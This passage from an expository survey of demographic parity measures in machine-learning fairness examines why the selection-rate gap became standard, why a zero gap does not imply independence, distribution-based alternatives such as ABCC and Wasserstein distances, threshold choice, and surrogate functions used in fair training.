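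The toolkits include methods for reducing bias as well as measures of it. Hort and colleagues counted 13 such methods in AI Fairness 360 as of March 2023, four in Fairlearn and three in Themis-ml. Ten of the 15 most cited works in their survey had an implementation in a toolkit. A researcher comparing a new method with well-known older ones could therefore get the older methods and the measure from the same toolkit.

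Toolkits may explain why the measures are now used together, but not where the habit began, since the gap was nearly a decade old when the toolkits appeared. AI Fairness 360 has functions for the parity difference, the average odds difference, the equal opportunity difference and the selection-rate ratio, the four most common measures in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's list. The datasets fit this explanation too. The toolkit includes a loader for the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American study of health spending. That dataset appears in 18% of the studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo surveyed, but in only 4% of the experimental papers in the earlier survey. This evidence is circumstantial, because neither survey recorded which software the researchers used.

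### Reasons that researchers have given

Counting how often papers use a measure does not show why people chose it. Some papers give reasons, but a good argument for a measure may have had little to do with its popularity.

The best-documented argument for the gap is that it does not depend on recorded outcomes. Calders and Verwer wanted predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute because the process that produced the labels might have been biased, for instance by racial discrimination. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau that records a match as successful if the company hired the applicant. If companies favoured white men for senior posts, a model can reproduce these records perfectly and still discriminate. They conceded that even requiring high accuracy is then debatable, because accuracy is measured against the biased labels. Ceccon and colleagues similarly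 consider demographic parity especially relevant when reliable outcomes are hard to get and the positive decision is desirable, as in employment and credit.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) provides some evidence for this argument. The study trained three kinds of classifier on 14 common fairness datasets and calculated how large the true value of each disparity measure could be if the data contained a given amount of measurement bias. Small amounts of bias were enough to make the original measurements meaningless. Demographic parity was more robust than the measures that depend on outcomes, as one would expect, because changing the recorded outcomes after the decisions have been made cannot change the selection rates.

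But missing outcomes do not explain why the gap is so popular in experiments on benchmark datasets. Those datasets include recorded outcomes, which researchers already use to compute accuracy and could also use to compute equal opportunity. The missing-outcomes argument is stronger for a lender that has just made its decisions, or for a researcher who distrusts the labels.

Researchers also cite the law. Calders and Verwer mention laws against discriminatory decisions and the risk of huge fines. Kamiran and Calders discuss legislation on equal pay and credit, and a European ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that demographic parity is equivalent to a measure of representation that some legal frameworks recommend. These legal concerns are a reason to compare selection rates,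 but not specifically to subtract them. The American four-fifths rule, for example, uses a ratio, yet Hort and colleagues found the ratio in fewer than half as many papers as the difference.

The gap also became the usual measure because it is convenient. Barr and colleagues point out that equal opportunity, demographic parity and equalized odds are all easy to calculate because they need only the counts of correct and incorrect decisions in each group. The gap needs even less data, only the size of each group and the number of people selected from it, and a toolkit can calculate it with one line of code.

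However, equal opportunity also takes one line of code, so convenience better explains why group measures are popular than why the gap is the most popular of them. Barr and colleagues found no causal measures in the 21 papers they examined, and no measures of whether similar individuals get similar treatment. Causal measures require assumptions about how people's characteristics influence one another, and measures of similar treatment require someone to define similarity.

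### Reasons that are plausible but undocumented

Some researchers may like the gap because they can train a model to reduce it. Most training algorithms adjust a model step by step using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective. The score gap has a usable gradient, but the decision gap does not, because a decision jumps from refusal to approval at the threshold. This could matter to many researchers, since 212 of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected intervene during training.

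This explanation has two problems. First, one can just as easily average scores over only the people who have the favourable outcome, which gives equal opportunity a usable gradient too. Second, researchers used the gap before gradients were relevant to it. Massaging changes labels, and Calders and Verwer's two-model method adjusts probabilities in a naive Bayes model. Kamishima and colleagues trained by gradient, but with a penalty based on mutual information, and they computed the gap only afterwards.

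The gap also suits the way researchers set up their datasets. It is simplest to calculate with two groups and a yes-or-no decision, and most of the papers in the survey by Hort and colleagues use that setup. Kamiran and Calders assumed it from the start. They wrote that an attribute with many values can be reduced to two by keeping the disadvantaged group and replacing all the other values with a single new one.

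Later researchers often simplified groups in a similar way. AI Fairness 360 reduces the six racial categories in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants to two, "Caucasian" and "not Caucasian". *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that researchers commonly excluded small groups, either by removing them or by merging them into one group called "other", often simply to reduce many groups to two.

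It is hard to say whether the two-group measure or the two-category data came first. A measure designed for two groups encourages researchers to merge categories, and data with two categories makes that measure look sufficient. This gives the gap no advantage over equal opportunity, which is just as easy to compute for two groups.

### Precedent and comparison

A researcher with a new method has to show that it improves on older ones, and the easiest way is to use the measure already reported for them. Suppose an earlier paper reported an accuracy of 81% and a gap of 0.02. A researcher who also reports accuracy and the gap can compare the new results directly with those figures, but reporting only equal opportunity would require running the older method again to measure it there too.

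Rerunning an earlier method was often difficult. Hort and colleagues found code for only 192 of the 341 publications they reviewed, including 46% of papers from 2018, 49% from 2019 and 71% from 2020. When code was missing, the easiest way to compare methods was to use the published numbers.

Of the 324 experimental papers, 308 compared their results with at least one baseline, and 254 used the original model without any fairness method as one. Later papers used 137 published methods as benchmarks, and methods that relabel or resample the training data, as Kamiran and Calders had done, were among the five most popular. Yet many papers compared their method with no other fairness method, including 44% of those that proposed changing the data before training, 36% of those with methods applied during training, and 31% of those with methods applied afterwards. Those researchers did not need the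 gap to compare their results with earlier ones, though they may still have chosen it because readers knew it.

Yeh and colleagues talked to the teams behind five papers from the 2021 and 2022 FAccT conferences that had used either a difference or a ratio in training. All five teams had used the difference, and all said they had done so only because earlier work had, not for any theoretical or practical advantage.

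This is the best evidence that imitation played a part, but it covers only one step of the choice. Researchers first decide which rate to compare, such as the selection rate or the true positive rate, and then whether to subtract or divide. Yeh and colleagues asked only about the second step. A team could have chosen its rate for good reasons and still have copied the subtraction. The sample is also small, with five teams from one conference, and Yeh and colleagues do not say how they selected them.

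The literature did contain a sound argument for using the difference, even if the five teams had not relied on it. Žliobaitė advised against ratios, and Hort and colleagues repeat that advice.

### The Adult dataset

Calders and Verwer used a dataset known as Adult, which Kamishima and colleagues reused. It contains records from the 1994 US census, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Hort and colleagues found it in 249 of the 324 experimental papers, or 77%. COMPAS came second with 51%, and the German credit data third with 30%.

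Most researchers test their methods on very few datasets, so Adult often makes up a large part of the evidence. Papers used 2.7 datasets on average, and most often two. Of the 81 real datasets in the survey, 48 appeared in only one paper. Adult was still the most common dataset in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's review, where 48 of the 95 studies used it.

The Adult dataset reinforced the use of the gap partly because the gap reliably appears in it. In the version used by Calders and Verwer, the base rates of men and women differ by 0.19. When they trained a naive Bayes classifier on this data, the gap in the predictions rose to 0.34, and removing sex from the features lowered it only to 0.28. Anyone with a new method therefore had a large gap to reduce and could try to improve on both this inadequate fix and an older result.

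A small gap is also easy to achieve on this dataset. Since only about 24% of the people have high incomes, a rule that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time and has a gap of zero. The strictest setting that Kamishima and colleagues tried was 76.9% accurate, barely better than that rule.

Hort and colleagues recommend that new papers use at least Adult and COMPAS, so that results are easy to compare with existing work. This is sensible for a single paper, but if everyone does it, the two datasets stay dominant whatever their faults. Simson and colleagues describe this as a risk of self-perpetuating practices, in which published studies set the standard for later ones. The same process can keep the gap in use, because the older Adult results that researchers compare new work with often include it.

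The Adult dataset has considerable faults. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding and colleagues showed that the measured fairness of a model, and the apparent success of methods for improving it, depend on the income threshold. The dataset sets this threshold at $50,000, a figure that no real decision depends on. A different threshold changes how many men and women count as high earners, and so changes the gap that a model learns from the data. If the threshold were $1 million, hardly anyone would be above it and the gap would be close to zero, even though men's and women's earnings would be the same as before.

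The people in Adult are also not applying for a loan, a job or anything else that a decision-maker could give to more women. The outcome to be predicted is whether they have a high income. The dataset can show that a method reduces a difference in predictions, but not what would happen to people if a bank or an employer used that method. Hort and colleagues cite a similar objection to the use of COMPAS, by Bao and colleagues, who argue that researchers should not use such data as a generic example without considering how the criminal justice system works.

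Relying on a few datasets also limits which disparities researchers measure. A gap between men and women is easy to compute and compare on Adult. But none of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues studied records religion, so researchers can't use them to compute a gap between religious groups, even though all the anti-discrimination laws and charters surveyed protect religion. Three of the datasets record disability or health conditions, but no experiment used them as the sensitive attribute. For 47 of the 280 experiments, the publication gave too little information even to guess which attributes the researchers had treated as sensitive.

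Ding and colleagues built replacement datasets from US census surveys of 2014 to 2018. Only three of the 324 papers in the survey by Hort and colleagues used them, but more recent work uses them more often. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tests large pretrained models for tabular data on 120 tasks drawn from the 2018 survey. The tasks combine five prediction problems, such as employment and travel time, with three sensitive attributes and eight states. Another 12 tasks come from six older benchmarks.

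This is a much broader test than Adult alone, but the measures are familiar. Kenfack and colleagues report the demographic parity difference, the equal opportunity difference and the equalized odds difference, usually averaging each over all 120 tasks. Their running example is a bank predicting whether a client will earn more than $50,000.

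## Why a gap of zero does not show independence

A score gap of zero means that two groups have the same average score, and a decision gap of zero means that they have the same selection rate at one threshold. Neither shows that the scores are independent of the group. For this reason, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Retiring ΔDP* that researchers should stop using the gap, often written ΔDP. They proposed two replacements that are zero only if the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups. Their reasoning is sound, but how much the problem matters depends on how people use the scores.

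### Two examples in which a gap is zero

Han and colleagues call the score gap and the decision gap the "de facto" measures of demographic parity. That slightly overstates their use, since fewer than half of the papers surveyed by Hort and colleagues used the gap, but it is still a common measure. If a model can reach a gap of zero and still treat the groups differently, researchers who rely on the gap may develop methods that produce such models.

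The example for the score gap has eleven people. In group 0, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. In group 1, all six people score 0.5. The average in group 0 is

(4 × 0.4 + 0.9) ÷ 5 = 0.5

so the score gap is zero. Yet anyone who knows a person's score can tell which group the person belongs to, which is the opposite of independence. The selection rates also differ at most of the thresholds that separate these people:

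| Threshold | Group 0 selected | Group 1 selected | Group 1 minus group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or lower | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 20% | 100% | +0.8 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 20% | 0% | −0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The signed score gap averages these differences in selection rate over all thresholds, so the positive and negative ones cancel out. Group 1's rate is 0.8 higher over a range of thresholds 0.1 wide, and group 0's rate is 0.2 higher over a range 0.4 wide. Multiplying each difference by its width gives 0.08 in both cases, so the gap is zero.

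The example for the decision gap has four people. Group 0 scores 0.35 and 0.55, and group 1 scores 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group passes, so the decision gap is zero. At 0.6, nobody in group 0 passes but one of the two people in group 1 still does, so the gap is 0.5. (The paper gives 0.67, which is a misprint.)

In both examples, the other version of the gap reveals the disparity. The eleven people have a decision gap of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.5, and the four people have a score gap of 0.1. But both gaps can be zero even when the scores depend on group. Suppose a lender gives two applicants from group A scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and two from group B scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The average scores are equal, and so are the selection rates at a threshold of 0.5. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.7, it approves half of group A and none of group B.

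This can also happen with real data. On one of the newer census datasets, Han and colleagues found a model for which both gaps were close to zero, although men's and women's scores had visibly different distributions. On the older Adult dataset, the corresponding model had a decision gap of 0.155, which was large enough to show the problem.

### Measures of the whole distribution

The stricter condition requires the scores themselves to be independent of the group. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) had already called this strong demographic parity, and *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) uses the same name. Other papers treat it as the ordinary meaning of demographic parity. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that a prediction meets demographic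 parity if the largest difference between the groups' cumulative curves is zero. A cumulative curve shows the share of a group that scores at or below each possible score.

Han and colleagues added two criteria for judging a measure of demographic parity:

- Sufficiency: the measure is zero if and only if the scores are independent of the group.
- Fidelity: the measure stays the same when someone rescales the scores without changing their order.

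The score gap fails the sufficiency test, as the eleven people show, and so does the decision gap at any single threshold. The two replacements are areas between curves. One uses density curves, which show how common each score is within a group:

density area = ∫₀¹ |f₀(x) − f₁(x)| dx

Here f₀ and f₁ are the density curves of groups 0 and 1. The result lies between 0, when the curves coincide, and 2, when the groups have no scores in common. The other replacement uses the cumulative curves F₀ and F₁, and lies between 0 and 1:

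cumulative area = ∫₀¹ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

The literature abbreviates these measures as ABPC and ABCC. Both meet the sufficiency criterion.

The cumulative area is the average, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the absolute decision gap it is meant to replace. A group's selection rate at a threshold is one minus the height of its cumulative curve there, so the vertical distance between the two groups' curves is the absolute decision gap at that threshold. Because the gaps are absolute values, an advantage for one group at low thresholds cannot cancel an advantage for the other at high ones. For the eleven people, the area is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16.

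The cumulative area can therefore never be smaller than the score gap. The two are equal when the same group is ahead or level at every threshold, as with the four people, for whom both are 0.10. The cumulative area adds information only when the curves cross.

The cumulative area is also a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. The work is the share of people moved times the distance they move. To give the five people in group 0 the same scores as group 1, one would raise 80% of them by 0.1 and lower 20% of them by 0.4:

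0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16

Jiang and colleagues had already proved that this distance equals the average decision gap. They also proved that both equal the share of decisions that would change, at a threshold chosen at random, if one group's scores were moved as little as possible to match the other's. In the example, 16% of the decisions about group 0 would change. Han and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and describe their own contribution as starting from the criteria and checking which measures meet them.

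The measures give very different pictures of the two examples:

| Measure | Eleven people | Four people |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| Decision gap at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Decision gap at 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Largest decision gap at any threshold | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative area | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Density area | 2 | 2 |

A handful of exact scores has no density curve, so the last row adds up the differences between the groups' shares at each score. The density area is 2, its maximum, in both examples because the groups have no score in common. It would still be 2 if everyone in one group scored 0.50 and everyone in the other scored 0.51.

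De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, prefer the cumulative area for this reason. In their first example, the groups differ only in that one is more common around a score of 0.75 and the other around 0.90. In the second, the same differences occur around 0.85 and 0.90. The density area is the same in both examples, but the cumulative area is smaller in the second because fewer thresholds fall between the two scores.

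The cumulative area has since appeared in other work. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* lists it with older measures such as accuracy parity.

### Whether rescaling the scores should matter

The cumulative area fails the fidelity criterion. Suppose the four people's scores change from 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 to 0.44, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.56. Their order and the decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but the cumulative area falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The density area stays at 2. Han and colleagues prove that such changes do not affect the density area, but they make no such claim in their theorem about the cumulative area.

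*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023), by Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann of the German credit bureau SCHUFA, treats this as a practical weakness. A company could stretch the parts of the scale where the groups have similar selection rates and shrink the parts where they do not, which would hide a disparity without helping anyone in the disadvantaged group. The problem can also arise unintentionally. In logistic regression, either the weighted sum or the resulting probability can serve as the score. Both rank people identically, but the average decision gap depends on which one the analyst uses.

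They solve this by changing how the average weights the thresholds. They use the score of a randomly chosen person as the threshold, so parts of the scale with more people count for more, rather than every point counting equally. For the four people, two of the four possible thresholds give a gap of 0.5 and the other two give a gap of zero, so the average is 0.25. It stays 0.25 after the rescaling because the measure depends only on people's ranks. For continuous scores, the measure also meets the sufficiency criterion.

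The largest decision gap at any threshold, which Feng and colleagues use in their definition, also meets both criteria. It is 0.5 for the four people both before and after the rescaling. Its weakness is that a disparity in a very narrow range of scores can determine the result.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, require the opposite of fidelity. They argue that a measure should change when someone transforms the scores, because the distances between scores matter as well as their order. They worked at Discover, an American lender, where the strategies that use a model may depend on the values of its scores.

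The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular use than in general. If a lender only ranks applicants and approves the top 420, a rank-based measure is appropriate, since stretching the scale changes nobody's outcome. If the lender sets each borrower's interest rate in proportion to the score, moving two groups' scores from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.49 and 0.51 makes their rates more similar, but a rank-based measure stays the same and does not reflect the improvement.

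### Estimating the curves

The density area passes both tests of Han and colleagues, but it is harder to estimate because the analyst must turn a finite list of scores into a smooth curve. The usual method, kernel density estimation, replaces each score with a small bump and adds the bumps together. The analyst must also choose their width. Narrow bumps can make two similar groups look different because their members happen to have slightly different scores, while wide bumps erase real differences.

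The cumulative curve needs no such choice, since the analyst only counts how many people score at or below each value. Han and colleagues derive bounds on the mean squared error of both estimates. As the number of people, N, grows, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N for the cumulative area and 1/N^0.8 for the density area. With 100 times as many people, the first bound falls by a factor of 100 and the second by about 40. In their simulations, the cumulative area also had the smallest relative error, while mutual information, on which Kamishima and colleagues based their measure, had the largest.

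Their code for the density area also introduces error because it adds up only the area between 0 and 1, while the bell-shaped bumps it uses spread some of the density outside that range. This matters most for a model whose scores cluster near 0 or 1.

Estimates of the density area can also be very unstable. In ten runs of one method on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the density area averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.43, while the score gap averaged less than 0.01. Researchers who want to replace the gap therefore have good reason to choose the cumulative area or its rank-based version, even though only the density area formally meets both of the original criteria.

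### One threshold or many

If a decision-maker uses one fixed threshold and only the decisions matter, a decision gap of zero is demographic parity, as Han and colleagues concede. They call a zero gap insufficient because they define demographic parity as independence of the scores. Jiang and colleagues instead use "demographic parity" for decisions and "strong demographic parity" for scores. The four people are not a counterexample for a school that admits everyone who scores at least 0.5 and never uses a threshold of 0.6.

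The objection is stronger when the threshold changes or someone other than the developer chooses it. A university's threshold depends on how many people apply each year, and a doctor may lower the threshold for a diagnosis when a patient has a family history of the disease. Miroshnikov and colleagues report that developers in the financial industry generally do not know the threshold when they build a model. Becker and colleagues mention COMPAS, which one organisation developed and others use. They also mention loans whose price depends on the score, where there may be no threshold. *AdapFair* (2024) adds that even a carefully chosen threshold may not give parity on a new dataset.

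Jiang and colleagues showed how misleading a single threshold can be. They adjusted the scores of a logistic regression model with a method based on the work of Hardt and colleagues. The method adds a constant to every score in a group so that the groups have equal selection rates at a threshold of 0.5. They then measured the disparity at 0.5 and its average over 100 evenly spaced thresholds. The figures below add up each group's difference from the overall selection rate, so they can exceed 1.

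| Dataset | At 0.5, before | At 0.5, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.367 |
| Adult | 0.413 | 0.327 | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| German credit | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.102 | 0.045 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.581 | 0.226 | 1.402 | 0.536 |

The adjustment reduced the disparity at 0.5 in every dataset, but in two of them it increased the average. In the Bank Marketing data, which records whether customers opened a term deposit, the disparity between five age groups almost disappeared at 0.5 while the average nearly tripled. Adding a constant shifts a group's whole cumulative curve sideways, which can bring the curves together at one point and push them apart elsewhere. This wouldn't matter to a bank that always used 0.5, but a bank that later changed its threshold could create a larger disparity than it started with.

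Averaging over every threshold can be excessive too. De Vos and colleagues agree that a single threshold is too narrow, but consider the density and cumulative areas too rigid because they include thresholds that nobody would use. A phone company that offers discounts to the customers most likely to leave might have money for more discounts in one month than in the next, but it will never offer them to everyone. They therefore start the integral at the lowest threshold that the company might use, τ:

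restricted cumulative area = ∫ from τ to 1 of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

In the eleven-person example, a lender that never sets its threshold below 0.5 has a restricted area of 0.08 instead of 0.16. All of this area favours group 0, because the range in which group 1 has the advantage is excluded.

De Vos and colleagues tested whether restricting a fairness penalty to the highest scores in each group achieves parity with less loss of predictive performance than applying it to all scores. They trained models with each penalty on two datasets about customers who leave and on the Adult data. Within the range of thresholds that mattered, the restricted penalty gave better combinations of predictive performance and parity on all three datasets. When they added different amounts of bias to one of the customer datasets, the two penalties performed about equally well at the lowest level of bias. The advantage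 of the restricted penalty grew with the bias and with the lowest usable threshold.

This result is unsurprising, since the comparison counted parity only in the range that the restricted penalty was designed for. But it does show that parity at irrelevant thresholds can have a real drawback. The restricted penalty is risky if the company guesses the range wrongly. If the company later gets a much larger budget and lowers its threshold below τ, it will be using scores that nobody has checked for parity.

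A decision-maker with a few known thresholds can more simply report the decision gap at each one. A lender with separate thresholds for car loans and mortgages needs two gaps, and would learn more from a plot of the gap against the threshold than from any single area. The areas are most useful for ranking many models or training one, since both tasks require a single number.

### When equal averages are the aim

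The example of the eleven people is an objection to the score gap only if equal averages are not enough. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) argue in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* that equal averages are sometimes enough for models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, instead of a class. If the concern is that one group gets systematically lower predictions, requiring full independence can reduce accuracy for no benefit, because it also restricts the spread and shape of each group's predictions.

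They give the example of a website that recommends jobs. It should not, on average, show women lower-paid jobs than it shows men. But men and women may differ in how much they value remote work, flexible hours or a short commute, so forcing the whole distribution of recommendations to be identical for both groups could make the recommendations less useful to everyone.

They measure the disparity by the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute. With two groups, this is the product of the groups' shares of the population times the squared score gap. For the lender with 60% of applicants in group A and average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, it is

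0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.0096

It is zero exactly when the score gap is zero, so a value of zero does not show independence either. However, it also works for attributes that take many values, such as age or the ethnic composition of a town.

A simulation by Petrulionyte and colleagues shows how much full independence can cost. The outcome depends on two features. The average of one feature varies with the sensitive attributes. The other feature has an average of zero for everyone, but its spread varies with them. A model with equal averages must give up the first feature and can keep the second. A linear model with fully independent predictions must give up both. Their formula for the mean squared error of a linear model gives these results:

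| Requirement | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Equal averages | 1.01 |
| Full independence | 6.01 |

An error of 6.01 is no better than the error from predicting the same value for everyone. A non-linear model could, for example, reduce the error to about 3.4 by using only the sign of the second feature, which does not depend on the sensitive attributes. That is still more than three times the error with equal averages. The difference is this large because the simulation was designed to make the second feature by far the more important one.

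The evidence from real data is weaker. Petrulionyte and colleagues compared their two methods with four others on 21 public datasets, treating some ordinary features as sensitive. One of their methods most often had the lowest error for a given limit on the variance of the averages. But they measured parity by that same variance, which their methods reduce, and three of the four alternatives did not aim at full independence either. Two penalised only linear associations with the sensitive attributes, and one was designed to equalise averages. On data about crime in American communities, one of the linear penalties did about as well as their methods over most of the range.

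Two groups can also have equal averages and still differ in a way that many people would object to. Suppose the eleven scores are salaries, in units of $100,000, for the jobs that the website recommends. Four people in group 0 see jobs that pay $40,000 and one sees a job that pays $90,000, while everyone in group 1 sees jobs that pay $50,000. Both groups average $50,000, but 80% of group 0 gets a worse recommendation than anyone in group 1. Petrulionyte and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not control such differences and warn against using it where the whole distribution has to be equal.

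Comparing averages is easiest to defend when the total matters, as it might for a regulator who compares what two groups pay for insurance overall, and hardest to defend when someone will use the predictions to make yes-or-no decisions. An employer who interviewed only candidates with a score of at least 0.5 would interview everyone in group 1 but only one in five people from group 0, even though the gap in average scores is zero.

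## What happens when a model is trained to shrink the gap

Developers also train or adjust models to shrink the gap. Most training methods cannot reduce the decision gap directly, so they reduce a related quantity, such as the score gap. This can leave much of the decision gap in place. In one experiment on the Adult census data, training almost eliminated the score gap between men and women but left 71% of the decision gap.

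### Four ways to make a model meet parity

The simplest method is a fairness penalty, which changes the training objective to

prediction loss + λ × gap

The prediction loss measures how far the scores are from the recorded outcomes. At each step, the training program computes the loss and the gap on a batch of past cases, then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the sum of the loss and λ times the gap. A larger λ gives the gap more weight relative to the loss. Suppose the lender's model has a loss of 0.60 and a score gap of 0.20, and some change would raise the loss to 0.62 and lower the gap to 0.15. If λ is 1, the change lowers the sum from 0.80 to 0.77, so the program makes it. If λ is 0.2, the change would raise the sum from 0.64 to 0.65, so the program doesn't make it.

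Constrained optimisation looks for the lowest prediction loss among the models whose gap stays within a limit, τ:

minimise prediction loss, subject to |gap| ≤ τ

With a constraint, the developer can state a tolerance such as 0.05 directly, whereas with a penalty they have to try several values of λ to find one that gives an acceptable gap. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, prefer constraints for this reason. In their experiments, raising λ to shrink the gap further could also reduce accuracy much more than a constraint did.

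Adversarial training uses two networks. One scores the applicants, and the other, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the scores alone. The developer trains the first network both to predict repayment and to make the adversary fail. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, no adversary can do better than always guessing the larger group, so this method aims to make the whole score independent of group. But an adversary can also fail because it is weak or badly trained. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training as unstable, computationally intensive and dependent on careful tuning.

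The last method leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold, as Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. The lender would rank applicants by score within each group and approve the top 42%. This requires no gradient and directly controls the gap in decisions, though only at the chosen thresholds. The lender must also know each applicant's group when it decides.

| Method | What the developer sets | What the method controls |
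|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty | The weight λ | Usually a substitute for the decision gap |
| Constrained optimisation | The limit τ | Usually a substitute for the decision gap |
| Adversary | The weight on making the adversary fail | How well the adversary can guess the group from the score |
| Group-specific thresholds | One threshold per group | The decision gap at those thresholds |

Separate thresholds imply different views about the cost of errors, as Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, point out. For a calibrated score, the best threshold is

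cost of a wrong approval ÷ (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal)

with both costs measured relative to the correct decision. A lender that uses a threshold of 6/7 for group A and 3/4 for group B acts as if a bad loan cost six times what a good one earns in group A, but only three times in group B.

### Why training needs a substitute for the decision gap

Most small changes to a model leave the decision gap unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and an applicant from group B scores 0.42. If the score rises to 0.43, the applicant is still refused and the gap stays the same. When a score crosses the threshold, the gap jumps by 1/400, because group B has 400 applicants. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the training program cannot use it to adjust the model.

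Researchers replace the jump with a smoother function, called a surrogate. Let t be an applicant's distance from the decision boundary, positive for people the model approves and negative for people it refuses. The decision itself is a step function of t, worth 1 above zero and 0 below. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, compare several substitutes, including these:

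| Function | Formula | Value at t = −0.5 | Value at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | 1 if t > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear | t | −0.5 | 5 |
| Hinge | max(t + 1, 0) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Sigmoid | 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t) | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Steep sigmoid | 1 ÷ (1 + e^−10t) | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The training program averages the surrogate within each group and reduces the difference between the averages. Logistic regression and many neural networks turn t into a score with the sigmoid function. For these models, with a threshold of 0.5, the score gap is the gap measured with the sigmoid surrogate.

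A popular surrogate from 2017, by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, is the covariance between a person's group and t. With two groups, it equals

share in A × share in B × (average t in A − average t in B)

For the lender, the covariance is 0.24 times the difference between the averages, so it is the linear surrogate multiplied by a constant. A limit on the covariance is useful because it is convex for linear models. If the prediction loss is also convex, an optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than the best one.

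### When the surrogate misses the gap

The covariance can be zero while the selection rates are far apart. Suppose each group has ten people. In group A, five have t = 1 and five have t = −1. In group B, nine have t = −1 and one has t = 9. Group B's average is zero because the one person far above the boundary offsets the nine below it. Group A's average is also zero, so the covariance is zero, but the model approves 50% of group A and 10% of group B.

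People far from the boundary are common enough in real data to matter. Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on three datasets and classed 7.6% of the people in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in Bank Marketing as unusually far away, nearly all of them on the favourable side. Surrogates with no upper limit give such people far too much weight. In their experiments, a steeper sigmoid gave smaller decision gaps than the linear, hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates, which have no such limit, and its results varied less between runs.

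Another weakness of the linear surrogate is that it ignores the position of the boundary, as Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg pointed out in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020). In the ten-person groups, adding 2 to everyone's t makes the model approve everyone, which changes the decision gap from 0.40 to 0. Subtracting 2 instead leaves just one approval, in group B, and a gap of 0.10. The difference between the averages, and therefore the covariance, is zero in all three cases. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) had already noted that the threshold drops out of this constraint, but treated that as a simplification.

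The problem is worse for flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, varying the limit on the linear surrogate and the amount of regularisation, which keeps a model simple. For the most complex models, tightening the limit had no effect on the decision gap. They argue that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing a few people's scores by a large amount, which shifts the average score but barely changes the selection rates.

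Other surrogates follow the decision more closely but have their own problems. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes one that replaces the decision with min(0, t), which counts only how far people fall below the boundary. Lohaus and colleagues found that it was still a poor match for the decision gap and made the optimisation difficult. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) objected that nobody had shown how the covariance constraint relates to the measures people care about, and derived upper and lower bounds on the real measure from its surrogates. When Lohaus and colleagues tried bounds of this kind on a small artificial dataset, no model could satisfy them unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, which guarantees nothing because a decision gap cannot exceed 1.

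Their own method, SearchFair, trains the model with a surrogate but measures the decision gap itself. It first trains one model with no penalty and another with a penalty strong enough to reverse the gap, so that the other group is ahead. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with the penalty's weight, so some weight between these two must make it zero. SearchFair then halves the interval between the weights ten times, measuring the decision gap each time. On six datasets, it reliably reached gaps close to zero, and the only other method to do so was one designed for non-convex constraints. Methods that limited the linear surrogate to zero often left a substantial gap, especially with complex models.

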